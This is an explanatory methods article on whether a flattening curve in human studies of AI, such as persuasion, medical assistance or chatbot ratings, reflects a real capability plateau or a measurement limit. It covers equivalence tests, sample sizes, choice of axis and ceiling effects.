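# How to tell a capability plateau from measurement saturation in human studies of AI

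## What a flat curve in a human study of AI can mean

A human-subject evaluation measures an AI system by its effect on people or by their judgements of it. Researchers use these studies for abilities that show up only when a person is involved, such as shifting someone's opinion, helping a novice, or writing answers that readers rate highly. As developers release stronger models, researchers repeat the measurement and plot the results against model strength. If the curve rises and then goes flat, the newer models may be no better at the task, or the study may be unable to detect their improvement.

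In a hypothetical study, a research group tests four successive generations of a language model. In each round, the model argues for a policy in conversation with participants, who then rate their agreement from 0 to 100. The first generation shifts the average rating by 6 points, the second by 9, the third by 10.5 and the fourth by 10.8, so the gain between generations shrinks from 3 points to 1.5 and then to 0.3. These results could mean that AI persuasion has levelled off just under 11 points, but they fit several other explanations equally well.

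### Why the study needs people

An opinion experiment measures people's opinions before and after they interact with an AI. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated one of ten UK policy stances from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. An assistance trial compares how well people do a task with and without an AI. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), 1,298 UK adults had to work out what might be wrong with a patient in a written scenario and what to do about it. In a rating study, people judge the AI's answers. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors send a question to two anonymous models and vote for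 the better answer, a tie, or "both are bad".

Human studies are slower and more expensive than benchmarks, which score a model's outputs against a fixed set of questions and need no participants. When Bean and colleagues gave the scenarios directly to the three models in the trial, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions were almost unrelated to how well people did with them. The researchers then replaced the participants with language models that played the patient. These simulated users did better than the real ones, and their results correlated only weakly with those of real users.

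Persuasion has the same problem. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their mind. Each pair had one successful reply and one unsuccessful one, and eight models judged whether each reply would change the poster's mind. Their agreement with the human verdicts ranged from 0.079 to 0.178 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Guessing what will change one stranger's mind is hard, so a second human might not have scored high either. But the models agreed with one another considerably more than with the people, so averaging over a panel of simulated participants may not cancel out their errors.

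You can't predict how well a person will do with an AI by adding the person's score alone to the model's score alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that skill at working with an AI correlates only moderately with skill at solving problems unaided, so the ranking of people changes once they have an assistant.

### What the curve plots

The height of each point on the curve is a treatment effect, the difference in average outcome between people who use the AI and a comparison group. If people average 56 after arguing with the first-generation model, and a comparison group averages 50 after chatting about something neutral, the effect is 6 points. AI developers often call this "uplift", but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the two terms because uplift implies improvement, while a treatment effect can be zero or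 negative. The effect was negative on one outcome in the medical trial, where people without chatbots had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

A scale from 0 to 100 is bounded because it has a fixed lowest and highest value. Headroom is the distance between a person's starting score and the end of the scale. Someone who already agrees at 85 has 15 points of headroom, compared with 70 for someone at 30. A ceiling effect occurs when many scores pile up at the top and hide differences between people or models. A floor effect is the same thing at the bottom, as when a task is so hard that nearly everyone fails it with or without help. Pharmacologists also say "ceiling effect" when a higher dose of a drug does no more for the patient, but here the term describes only the scores. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who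 started out fairly opposed and 3.7 among those who started out fairly favourable, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that less headroom may be part of the reason.

The horizontal axis, or scaling axis, shows whatever measure of model strength the researchers chose: the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the computing power used in training, or the release date. Whether a curve is flat depends on that choice. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, estimated that the persuasive effect of short written messages grows by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of parameter count, or about 2.9 points for every tenfold increase in size. If successive generations in the constructed case grew in size by factors of roughly 11, 3.3 and 1.27, this rule gives gains of 3, 1.5 and 0.3 points. The curve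 then flattens when plotted by generation but is a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of size.

A model can also become more persuasive without more training compute. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o with the same estimated training compute, and the later one was 3.5 points more persuasive. An axis of training compute can't show this gain because both versions sit at the same point on it.

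### Five histories behind the same four numbers

If the axis is fair and the last gain really is tiny, the simplest explanation is a **capability plateau**, in which newer or larger models are no better at producing the effect under study. For example, the developer may have devoted the fourth generation's extra training to programming and mathematics, so when that model argues for the policy, it brings up the same facts as its predecessor in much the same order. A more persuasive model would have moved participants further, and the scale had room to record it.

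Suppose instead that the group picked a popular policy. The comparison group already averages 88 out of 100, so the average can rise by at most 12 points, and the four generations bring it to 94, 97, 98.5 and 98.8. The fourth model turns mild supporters into people who would knock on doors for the policy, but they mark 100, as they would have done after talking to the third. This is **instrument saturation**, in which models still differ but the scale, tasks or scoring can no longer show it. Tasks can saturate as well as scales. When human annotators checked one translation system's output for *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026), they found major errors in 15.8% of passages from a 2024 test set and 24.0% of passages from the 2026 set. The two checks used somewhat different annotators, so the gap is approximate, but a better translator would have fewer errors left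 to fix on the older texts.

Under a **human-side limit**, people cannot be moved or helped any further, however able the model. Suppose 27 of every 100 participants hold their view of the policy loosely, while the other 73 have settled it for reasons of faith or family and will not change it. A superb advocate can move the loosely committed from around 40 to 80, but no argument can resolve their remaining doubts. The average shift across all participants is therefore at most 27% of 40 points, or 10.8 points. No answer has moved near the end of the scale, yet no future model will do better with these people on this policy.

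A curve can also flatten because participants change over time. Suppose the rounds took place a year apart, each with new participants. By the fourth round, most of them use chatbots every day and have learned to distrust a fluent stream of statistics, so they move a quarter less than the first year's participants would have. The fourth model would have shifted the earlier group by 14.4 points, but it shifts this one by 10.8. This is a **shifting standard**, where the people judging demand more over time, so better models get the same scores. The mechanism is clearest in ratings. Chen and colleagues model a Chatbot Arena visitor as rejecting both answers when neither reaches a personal threshold of acceptable quality. If that threshold rises, visitors reject both answers more often, even though the models are the same. Among pairs of models that had not changed, the share of "both are bad"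 votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month.

The last explanation is **under-elicitation**, which means that the study's prompt, format or time limit, or the model's refusals, keep the model from showing its full ability. Elicitation is the work of bringing out that ability, through better prompts, further training or more computing time per answer. Perhaps the developer trained the fourth generation to stay balanced on politics, so that in one conversation out of five it lays out both sides and moves nobody. If it shifts people by 13.5 points in the other four, the average is again 10.8. Prompts alone can matter this much. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, telling the model to argue with facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.60 points, against 8.34 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes more generally that a capability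 claim that leaves out the elicitation describes only a testing configuration.

Benchmark research uses some of these words differently. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark "stagnated" when its top models are statistically indistinguishable, and "saturated" only when their scores are also close to the highest anyone has observed. Stagnation in this sense may be due to the models, noise or an insensitive test.

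More than one of these explanations can apply at once. Suppose the fourth generation could shift these participants by 13 points on a scale with no top. It refuses to take a side in one conversation out of ten, which lowers the average shift by 1.3 points. In the other conversations, the top of the scale cuts off a full point, which lowers the average by another 0.9. The study therefore measures a shift of 10.8 points. A group that fixes the refusals and reruns the study gets 12.0, and a group that keeps the refusals but uses a longer scale gets 11.7. Both groups would have found a real cause, but would be wrong to report it as the only one.

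### Better models and bigger effects

People who argue about a flat curve are often answering different questions. Some are asking whether the models are still improving at the task, and others whether the models' effect on people is still growing. The answers for the constructed case are as follows.

| If the explanation is | Is the fourth model better at the task? | Does its effect on people still grow? |
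|---|---|---|
| Capability plateau | No | No |
| Instrument saturation | Yes | Yes, beyond what the scale records |
| Human-side limit | Possibly | No |
| Shifting standard | Yes | Yes on the first year's participants, hardly on today's |
| Under-elicitation | Yes | Not under the study's conditions |

A model's ability and its measured effect on people can differ most when the limit is on the human side. Showing that a model is better at the task then takes evidence that doesn't depend on these participants, for example that debate judges prefer the fourth model's case, or that it moves a less settled audience further. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) gives a simple model of this limit in assisted work. It borrows from Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that the part of a job that cannot run in parallel limits the speedup from extra processors. If a job takes four hours, one of which needs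 the worker's own judgement, an assistant that does the other three hours' work ten times faster cuts the total to 1.3 hours. One that does it a hundred times faster cuts the total to 1.03 hours, saving only about sixteen more minutes. A trial that measures time saved would correctly show a nearly flat curve, but the curve would not show how much faster the second assistant is.

Someone deciding how to protect voters from chatbots cares about the effect on voters. If the curve is flat because of a true human-side limit, that is reassuring, at least for the audience, policy and length of conversation in the study. A forecaster can't use that limit to judge whether AI progress has stalled.

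### What the wrong label costs

Mistaking a flat score for a plateau can end safeguards or research too early. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists complacency and underinvestment in safety among the consequences of underestimating AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes how weak elicitation can leave a model with insufficient safeguards if a developer releases it widely and someone later discovers a technique that brings out more of its ability.

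Hackenburg and colleagues forecast in 2024 that larger models would bring static messages to an "imminent ceiling" of persuasiveness, at around 12 points. They noted that nobody had trained those models to persuade, and that the ceiling could be higher for models with such training. In 2026, conversations with leading models shifted opinions by 13.9 points. The two figures come from different countries and formats, so the later one does not refute the forecast, but it does show that the forecast was a poor guide to AI persuasion in general.

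The opposite mistake is to explain away every flat result as a measurement problem, which is harder to spot because it looks like caution. Someone convinced that models must be getting more persuasive can always say that the scale was too short, the participants had grown wary or the prompt was poor. Each explanation is plausible, and there is always another one. The Google DeepMind paper acknowledges this problem with elicitation, noting that a tester can always find another way to improve a model's performance, so there is no clear point at which they have done enough. If such explanations are always accepted, no result could ever count as "no effect", and regulators could end up restricting a system for a persuasive ability that no study has found. Anyone who says that a study has saturated should therefore make a prediction that could fail, stating on which scale, with which participants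 or under which prompt the fourth generation will beat the third, and by how much.

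## Check that the effect has stopped growing

The five explanations apply only if the effect has stopped growing, and often it hasn't. Some reported plateaus are slow rises plotted on an axis that makes them look flat. Others come from studies too small to detect the rise, or from comparing models that differ in more than their size.

### One fit, two plots

Under the log rule Hackenburg and colleagues reported in 2024, going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters adds 2.9 points of persuasion. The next 63 billion parameters add only 0.8 points, and 63 billion more on top of a 300-billion-parameter model add 0.24. If you plot the effect against the parameter count, it rises steeply and then seems to stop growing, even though it is a straight line against the logarithm of the count.

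The researchers printed the two plots side by side. The first version of their paper has "log scaling law" in its title, and the journal version is titled *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Both titles fairly describe the same fit.

Which axis to use depends on the question. Each further point of persuasion takes a model about 2.2 times as large, so someone paying for training faces shrinking returns, which the ordinary axis shows. The log axis is more useful for forecasting. If developers tripled the size of their models every year, this rule would give the same gain every year, about 1.4 points.

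A logarithmic curve has no upper limit, so it can't show on its own that persuasion is about to stop growing. The 2024 forecast of an imminent ceiling also relied on the finding that larger models seemed to do better mainly because they more often wrote coherent messages on the right topic, and that the best models already did this every time.

### Curves that can level off

An effect may also be levelling off on the log axis. To find out, fit some curves that can bend and see whether they do better than the straight line. With x for the logarithm of model size, the usual candidates are:

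- a straight line, a + bx
- a quadratic, a + bx + cx², which bends downwards if c is negative
- a levelling-off curve such as L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(x − m))), which rises towards an upper limit L

In 2024, Hackenburg and colleagues added quadratic and cubic terms and found no evidence that either improved on the line. For the 2025 conversation experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the line with a flexible curve that can take almost any smooth shape. They scored each by how well it predicted results left out of the fit, because a curve with more adjustable numbers will nearly always match the data it was fitted to more closely. The flexible curve did not predict significantly better, so they kept the line.

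This procedure keeps the straight line unless the data clearly favour something else, and data from a few models of similar size rarely do. In the hypothetical study, which ended at 10.8 points, a straight line on the log axis passes through all four results. A levelling-off curve with an upper limit of 13 points also comes within 0.35 points of each result, a difference too small for most studies to detect. For a fifth model ten times larger than the fourth, the line gives 13.7 points and the levelling-off curve 12.1. For one a hundred times larger, they give 16.6 and 12.7. Testing a much larger model is therefore a much better way to choose between the curves than retesting the existing four, even with many more people.

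*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fits the benchmark scores of about 7,000 model versions with a type of curve that always levels off. This suits the paper's purpose, which is to estimate the best score a developer can expect from a given training budget. But because every curve of this type has an upper limit, a good fit is no evidence of a plateau unless a curve without a limit fits worse.

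### Showing that a slope is flat

In the 2025 conversation experiments, models with their developers' own post-training (the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) had a slope of 0.32 points per tenfold increase in compute. The 95% interval, from −1.18 to 1.85, includes both zero and 1.59, the slope for all the models together, so the data are consistent with either no growth or steady growth.

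Alter and Counsell (2023), in *Determining Negligible Associations in Regression*, point out a problem with reading a non-significant slope as "no association". Small studies are the most likely to miss a tiny but real association, so the researchers with the least data are the most likely to conclude that there is none.

To show that a slope is flat, you need an equivalence test. Before collecting data, the researchers choose the smallest slope they would care about, δ. The test then starts from the assumption that the true slope is at least that steep, in one direction or the other, and asks whether the data rule this out. With an estimated slope b and a standard error SE, it calculates

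(b + δ) ÷ SE and (δ − b) ÷ SE

and declares the slope negligible if both exceed the critical value, which is 1.645 in a large study. This amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval of the slope lies entirely between −δ and +δ. The interval is 90% instead of the usual 95% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate.

Suppose δ is 1 point per tenfold increase in size, and two studies both estimate a slope of 0.2. If the standard error is 0.4, the interval runs from −0.46 to 0.86, within ±δ, so the slope counts as flat. If the standard error is 0.8, the interval runs from −1.12 to 1.52, beyond ±δ, so the result is inconclusive. Neither slope is significantly different from zero, so an ordinary significance test would give the same result for both.

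Conversely, an interval can exclude zero while the difference still counts as negligible. *Direct Preference Density Alignment* compared people's ratings of two audio systems on a 5-point scale, with a margin of 0.25 points. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229.

The hard part is choosing δ. *A statistical test to show negligible trend* (2005), a paper on wildlife populations, proposes treating a population as stable if it is growing or shrinking too slowly to double or halve in 20 years. It finds significant evidence of no trend in only one of the four amphibian populations it examines. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) bases its margin for comparing AI and human annotators on how much the humans differ among themselves. Similarly, a study of model scaling could run the same model twice and base δ on how far the two results differ. But this margin would reflect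 only measurement noise, and a regulator may care about smaller differences or only about much larger ones.

If researchers choose the margin after seeing the data, they can always find one that their result passes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting the smallest margin each result would pass as an "exclusion bound", meaning that the data rule out effects at least that large, without claiming that smaller effects don't matter. Researchers should also decide in advance which models the supposed plateau covers. If they pick the flattest stretch of a noisy curve and then test whether it's flat, the test will be biased toward finding a plateau.

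The choice of equivalence margin changed the result in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 47 people rated ten models' answers against expert references, and the researchers concluded that eight of the models had converged on a ceiling. All 28 pairs among those eight were equivalent with a margin of 5 percentage points, but only 24 were with a margin of 3 points. The other two models came much closer to the references, so the ceiling was not a limit on models in general.

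### How many people it takes

Studies often miss a rise because they are too small. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5% level, the true difference has to be about 2.8 times its standard error. The standard error of a difference between two averages is the square root of 2 × variance ÷ n, where n is the number of people per arm (the group assigned to one model). Solving for n gives

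n = 15.7 × variance ÷ difference²

Suppose answers on a 0 to 100 opinion scale have a standard deviation of 27 points, slightly less than if they were spread evenly over the whole scale. If each doubling of model size adds 1 point to the effect, detecting the difference between a model and one twice its size takes about 11,400 people per arm (15.7 × 27² ÷ 1²).

Asking people for their opinion before the conversation reduces the number of participants needed. If the earlier answer has a correlation of 0.8 with the later one, it accounts for 64% of the variance (0.8 squared). Adjusting for it leaves 36%, so the study needs about 4,100 people per arm. Comparing models that are further apart in size helps even more, because the required number is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between their effects. A tenfold gap in size is 3.3 doublings, or 3.3 points at one point per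 doubling.

| Difference to detect | People per arm | After adjusting for the earlier answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points (third to fourth hypothetical generation) | 127,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 point (one doubling) | 11,400 | 4,100 |
| 3.3 points (tenfold gap) | 1,000 | 380 |

The three large persuasion experiments of 2025 had 76,977 participants in total, spread over many models and prompts. Nobody is likely to run a study that can confirm a gain of 0.3 points between two model generations, so a flat last step in a curve of this kind is almost uninformative. Showing that a difference is smaller than a given size also takes slightly more participants than detecting a difference of that size. If two models are equally persuasive, a study needs about 12,500 people per arm, or 4,500 with the adjustment, for an 80% chance of confirming that they are within 1 point of each other.

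The 2024 experiment assigned about 350 people to each of its 14 smallest models and about 2,400 to each of its two largest. With the same standard deviation, a direct comparison could reliably detect a difference of at least 5.7 points between two of the small models, or 2.2 points between the two largest. The study could still estimate a slope because the fit used all 24 models.

Adding participants also doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from which messages each model happened to write. Each model in that experiment wrote 30 messages, three on each of ten issues, and Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the persuasiveness of individual messages varied with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. Even with unlimited participants, the gap between two models' averages would therefore have a standard error of about 0.9 points. A reliable comparison of models one doubling apart would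 need many more messages. Conversations mostly avoid this problem because the model writes something new for each participant.

To estimate the slope of a straight line, the best design assigns half the participants to the smallest model and half to the largest. This needs only a third as many people as spreading them evenly across the size range. But it can't detect a bend, so a study of plateaus has to assign some participants to the models in between.

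### What else changes along the axis

Larger models also tend to be newer, come from different companies and have had different post-training. Any of these differences can create an apparent plateau or hide a real one.

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 11.76 points in the 2025 experiments, against 10.51 for GPT-4.5 and 9.05 for Grok-3, which used an estimated 5.5 and 12 times as much training compute, respectively. From these three models alone, scale would appear to make models less persuasive. To separate size from post-training, Hackenburg and colleagues gave open models of many sizes the same post-training, and the larger ones were reliably more persuasive. The drawback of this method is that the public does not use these uniformly trained models.

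A company's models may also share a style or training data, so a curve that joins one company's small models to another's large ones confuses the effect of size with differences between the companies. The 2024 experiment used families of models that one developer had released in several sizes. When the researchers gave each family its own starting level in the analysis, the slope persisted.

Developers often don't publish the size of their best models, which are at the end of the curve, where a plateau would appear. In 2024, the researchers assumed that GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus had 300 billion parameters, while unconfirmed reports put them above a trillion. The fitted line predicts that a trillion-parameter model would be 1.5 points more persuasive than one with 300 billion, so the same measured effect could be on trend at one assumed size and well below the trend at another. The researchers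 got similar results when they repeated the analysis with sizes up to and beyond a trillion. In general, though, random errors in the sizes make the fitted slope flatter than the true one.

The score that a given amount of compute produces can also change over time. Zhang and colleagues fitted their curves to earlier models and checked them against later ones. The curves fit the later models well on four of six benchmarks, but in mathematics the best score for a given amount of compute kept rising. A plot that mixes models from different years can't separate that progress from the effect of compute.

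Pooling studies with different participants can also create a plateau. Suppose one study tests small models on people with loosely held views, and a later study tests large models on people with firm ones. The larger models may be more persuasive and still get the same scores. The standard remedy, which the 2025 analysis used, is to give each study its own baseline so that the slope comes only from comparisons within studies. This works best if every study includes the same unchanged model as an anchor. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which appeared in all three of the 2025 experiments, served this purpose.

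### Bends that depend on the unit

The choice of vertical scale can create or remove a bend, just as the choice of horizontal scale can. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, made this argument about memory research. Suppose that two groups learn the same material under different conditions, and one group's recall drops more between a short delay and a long one. The experiment measures the chance of a correct answer, but the theory is about how much information remains in memory. Depending on how the two are related, that group could be forgetting faster than the other, equally fast or more slowly. If one group recalls more at a given delay, we can still conclude that it remembers more, because more information always means a better chance of answering correctly.

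*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) uses a 100-kilometre drive to show that equal increases in speed can save very different amounts of time. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 saves about 14. An interaction occurs when the size of one effect depends on the level of something else. It is "removable" if some order-preserving change of scale makes it disappear.

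Diminishing returns are an interaction of this kind, because the gain from a doubling depends on how large the model already is. Imagine four generations of an assistant that bring novices' success rate on a task to 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The gains are 23, 15 and 7 percentage points, which looks like the start of a plateau. But each generation multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, so the trend is a straight line on a log-odds scale. The failure rate falls from 50% to 27%, 12% and 5%, and each generation removes a larger share of the remaining failures than the one before. Rohrer and Arslan's *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* lists bounded scales among the cases where an interaction can appear on one scale and disappear on another.

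In the 2024 persuasion data, larger models gained more persuasiveness on some issues, such as veterans' healthcare, than on others, such as affirmative action. Measured in points, returns diminished faster on affirmative action. But messages on that issue had smaller effects to begin with, and Hackenburg and colleagues left the question open, noting that the returns could reasonably be judged similar as a proportion of the average effect.

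AI capability has no natural unit. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same step in temperature at 10 degrees as at 90, but a 10-point rise in a test score may not take the same improvement at 40% as at 85%. Progress looks exponential when researchers plot the length of software tasks that models can complete, and much closer to linear when they plot a composite of benchmark scores, even though the two measures rank models in much the same order. So the claim that AI is slowing down can be true in one unit and false in another, and no fact about the models determines which unit is right.

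The practical question can still determine which unit to use. A hospital that wants to know how many more patients will choose the right treatment should count patients. If that number is growing more slowly, the hospital's returns are diminishing, regardless of how the log-odds change.

A complete lack of difference is more robust, because if people who talk to the third model give the same spread of answers as people who talk to the fourth, no rescoring of those answers can separate the groups. The whole spread has to match, not just the average. A model that moves everyone by 10 points has the same average effect as one that moves half the participants by 20 and the rest not at all, but the two differ in how many people they move by at least 15. Small differences near the end of a scale also need care, since another unit might make them look larger.

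Diminishing returns are weaker evidence of a plateau than indistinguishable effects, because the effect is still growing and the bend in the curve may come from the choice of axis. There is a plateau to explain only when the newest models' effects are indistinguishable within a margin set in advance, in a study with enough people to test it.

Even then, the models may differ. Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, asked professional translators to score Korean translations from 0 to 100. Some translations came from a single system, and others combined passages from several. The average scores were 86.1 and 86.9, equivalent within the researchers' margin of 3 points. When three raters saw matching passages side by side and had to pick the one that read like a single translator's work, they chose the single-system version 87.3% of the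 time.

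## Look for a ceiling in the answers people gave

If a curve really is flat, the easiest explanation to check is that people's answers have reached the top of the response scale. Researchers can check for a ceiling without a new study, because it changes the whole distribution of answers as well as the average.

### Equal gains that look like a plateau

Suppose six generations of a model argue for the same policy, and participants then rate their agreement from 0 to 100. Each rating reflects the participant's latent agreement, meaning how strongly they agree, which we can't observe directly. Latent agreement follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20, and each generation raises the mean by 10 points. Everyone whose latent agreement is above 100 marks 100.

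| Latent mean | Observed average | Gain | Answers at 100 | Standard deviation | Skew | Median | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 69.4 | – | 7% | 18.9 | −0.3 | 70 | 44 |
| 80 | 78.3 | 8.9 | 16% | 17.3 | −0.6 | 80 | 54 |
| 90 | 86.0 | 7.7 | 31% | 14.9 | −1.0 | 90 | 64 |
| 100 | 92.0 | 6.0 | 50% | 11.7 | −1.6 | 100 | 74 |
| 110 | 96.0 | 4.0 | 69% | 8.3 | −2.6 | 100 | 84 |
| 120 | 98.3 | 2.3 | 84% | 5.2 | −4.1 | 100 | 94 |

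The observed gain shrinks from 8.9 points to 2.3, although every generation adds the same 10 points. If everyone's latent answer rises by one point, only people below 100 can give a higher answer, so the average observed answer rises by one point times the share of people below 100. The average therefore rises by 84% of a small improvement when 16% of answers are at the top, and by 16% when 84% are. This holds for any distribution, as long as everyone's latent answer rises by the same amount.

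Dividing the observed gain by the average share of people below 100 also gives a quick correction. That share falls from 31% to 16% between the fifth and sixth generations, averaging about 23%. Dividing the observed gain of 2.3 points by 0.23 gives back the 10 points.

Another study with the same scale shows a true plateau, with an average of 59.8 for each of the last two generations. Only 2% of participants mark 100, the standard deviation is still about 20, and the 10th percentile is 34 both times. The scale had plenty of room for a larger effect, so the cause must be something else, such as a capability plateau or a human-side limit.

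An equivalence test on the averages can't distinguish the two studies. With 1,000 people per arm, the 90% interval for the gain from the fifth to the sixth generation in the table runs from 1.8 to 2.8 points. A researcher who had set a margin of 3 points would declare the two models equivalent.

### Checks that need no new data

The first step is to count how many people gave the highest possible answer to each model. *The General Hopelessness Scale* follows a guideline from Terwee and colleagues that a ceiling effect exists if at least 15% of participants get the highest possible score. By the rule above, having 15% of participants at the top shrinks a small measured effect by about 15%. That hardly matters if you want to know whether an AI persuades at all, but it can matter a lot if you want to know whether the gains are shrinking.

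A total score can hide a ceiling, so it is better to count top answers separately for each question. *Validity and reliability of the pediatric quality of life inventory™ 4.0* examined 16 versions of a questionnaire for children with burns. Between 28% and 55% of social functioning scores were at the maximum, but no more than 10.3% of total scores were. Satisfaction questions are especially prone to ceilings. In *Ceiling Effects in Satisfaction-Based Survey Items*, about half of the trainee science teachers gave the top answer on questions about their lectures, teaching materials and practical classes.

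A shrinking spread is another possible sign of a ceiling. In the table, the standard deviation falls from 18.9 to 5.2 as answers bunch up at 100. The simulations in *Adult Lifespan Cognitive Variability in the Cross-Sectional Cam-CAN Cohort* show that capping scores badly distorts the variance and lowers the mean, but affects the median less. The spread can also shrink because people come to agree. If a model brings everyone to a view close to 60, the standard deviation falls even though nobody is near the top.

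Skew measures how lopsided a distribution is, and it is negative when the longer tail is on the low side. A ceiling usually makes skew more negative, because high answers pile up while low ones stay spread out. Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor*, simulated several kinds of bounded data and found exceptions both to this pattern and to the usual drop in variance. In one kind, skew fell as the floor effect grew, and in another the variance rose. So spread and skew can support a diagnosis of a ceiling, but neither can establish it alone.

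If participants gave their opinion before the conversation, researchers can compare the models separately for people who started low and people who started high. In an example where the earlier answer has a correlation of 0.8 with the later latent answer, people who started 1.5 standard deviations below average gain 7.7 points between the fifth and sixth generations, while people who started one standard deviation above average gain less than 0.1. At a real plateau, even the people who started low would gain nothing.

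People who give an unusually low first answer tend to give a higher one later whatever they read, so the comparison needs to be between people who started at the same level and talked to different models. People who start high may also differ in other ways. For example, a committed supporter may have already heard every argument, which a longer scale wouldn't change.

You can also use quantile regression, which estimates the effect on a chosen percentile instead of on the average. In the table, the median rises by 10 points each time until it reaches 100 and then stops, while the 10th percentile rises by 10 points every time.

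Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, used this method on an AI system that helps people write a story about their own life after a policy failure, such as a cyberattack on satellites. The system made such risks feel closer, mostly in the lower quantiles. A ceiling would produce that pattern, but so would a system that mainly affects people who had thought the issue had little to do with them, which is how Ashkinaze and colleagues interpret it. To tell which, you would need the share of answers at the top of the scale.

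The final check is to compare the share of answers above each cut-point, which is a boundary between neighbouring answers on an ordered scale. Between the fifth and sixth generations, the share of answers at 60 or above rises from 99.4% to 99.9%, the share at 80 or above from 93.3% to 97.7%, and the share at 100 from 69.1% to 84.1%. The share of people giving the top answer rises by 15 percentage points while the average barely moves.

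With a normal distribution, you can convert each share into a distance between the cut-point and the mean, in standard deviations. This distance grows from 2.5 to 3 for the cut at 60, from 1.5 to 2 for the cut at 80, and from 0.5 to 1 for the cut at 100. Each grows by half a standard deviation, or 10 points, as you would expect if the whole distribution had moved. If the newer model had only narrowed the spread, the distance would have grown more for cut-points far from the mean than for those close to it.

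### Turning a scale into yes or no

Many studies report only the share of answers above one cut-point, such as the share of people who agree. In the example, the share of answers above 50 is 84% for the first generation, 93% for the second, 98% for the third and over 99% after that. Someone who reported only this share would see a plateau by the third or fourth generation, even though the average was still rising by 6 points.

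A yes-or-no outcome also requires more participants. To detect a small shift in normally distributed answers with no ceiling, a study needs 1.57 times as many people if it splits the answers at the median, 2.3 times as many if 84% of people are above the split, and 7.6 times as many if 98% are.

A severe ceiling can reverse this. Without a ceiling, a study needs about 63 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point latent gain between the fifth and sixth generations. With the ceiling, it needs about 143 per arm to compare averages but about 121 to compare the share answering 100, because most of the remaining information is in whether people reached the top. Researchers should still choose the cut-point in advance, because trying all of them and reporting the best makes a false positive more likely.

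### How ceilings mislead ordinary analyses

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2008), in *Investigating Ceiling Effects in Longitudinal Data Analysis*, simulated 200 people taking a test five times, with average scores growing in equal steps from 7.5 to 12.5. They capped the scores at 15, 14 or 13, so that 18%, 29% or 43% of people were at the cap by the last test. A standard growth model that ignored the cap estimated the 5-point growth as 4.75, 4.52 and 4.16 points, respectively.

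The caps also distorted the estimated shape of the growth. Without a cap, a test for whether the growth was straight or curved correctly identified a straight line in 95.4% of the simulations. That fell to 34.2% with the mildest cap, 2.2% with the middle one and zero with the severest. A quadratic term in the curve-fitting described in the previous section can therefore be highly significant and still reflect only the limits of the scale.

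Dropping the people at the cap didn't fix the estimates, because those people were the high scorers. The caps also made people who started higher appear to improve less. Under the severest cap, the correlation between starting score and improvement was −0.60, when the true correlation was zero.

Wang and colleagues then analyzed real data from 608 adults who heard a list of 12 words four times and recalled as many as they could each time. On the fourth attempt, 44% of people under 40 remembered all 12 words, compared with 16% of those aged 60 or over. In the ordinary analysis, the youngest group improved least, by 3.57 words compared with 3.81 for the oldest. In an analysis that allowed for the ceiling, the youngest group improved most, by 4.30 words compared with 3.96. If the groups had differed in the AI assistant they used instead of in age, the ordinary analysis would have ranked the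 best assistant last.

Adding participants doesn't remove the bias a ceiling causes. Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, simulated people taking a test before and after some treatment. When the true gain was half a standard deviation and the two sets of scores had equal spread, the ordinary estimate of the gain was about 15%, 28% and 39% too small with 10%, 20% and 30% of the first scores at the ceiling.

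The ordinary test also produced false positives when the later scores had a spread 1.5 times as large. With no true gain and 30% of the first scores at the ceiling, it gave a significant difference in 46% of simulations with 100 people and 99% with 500. The rate rose with sample size because the estimate was biased.

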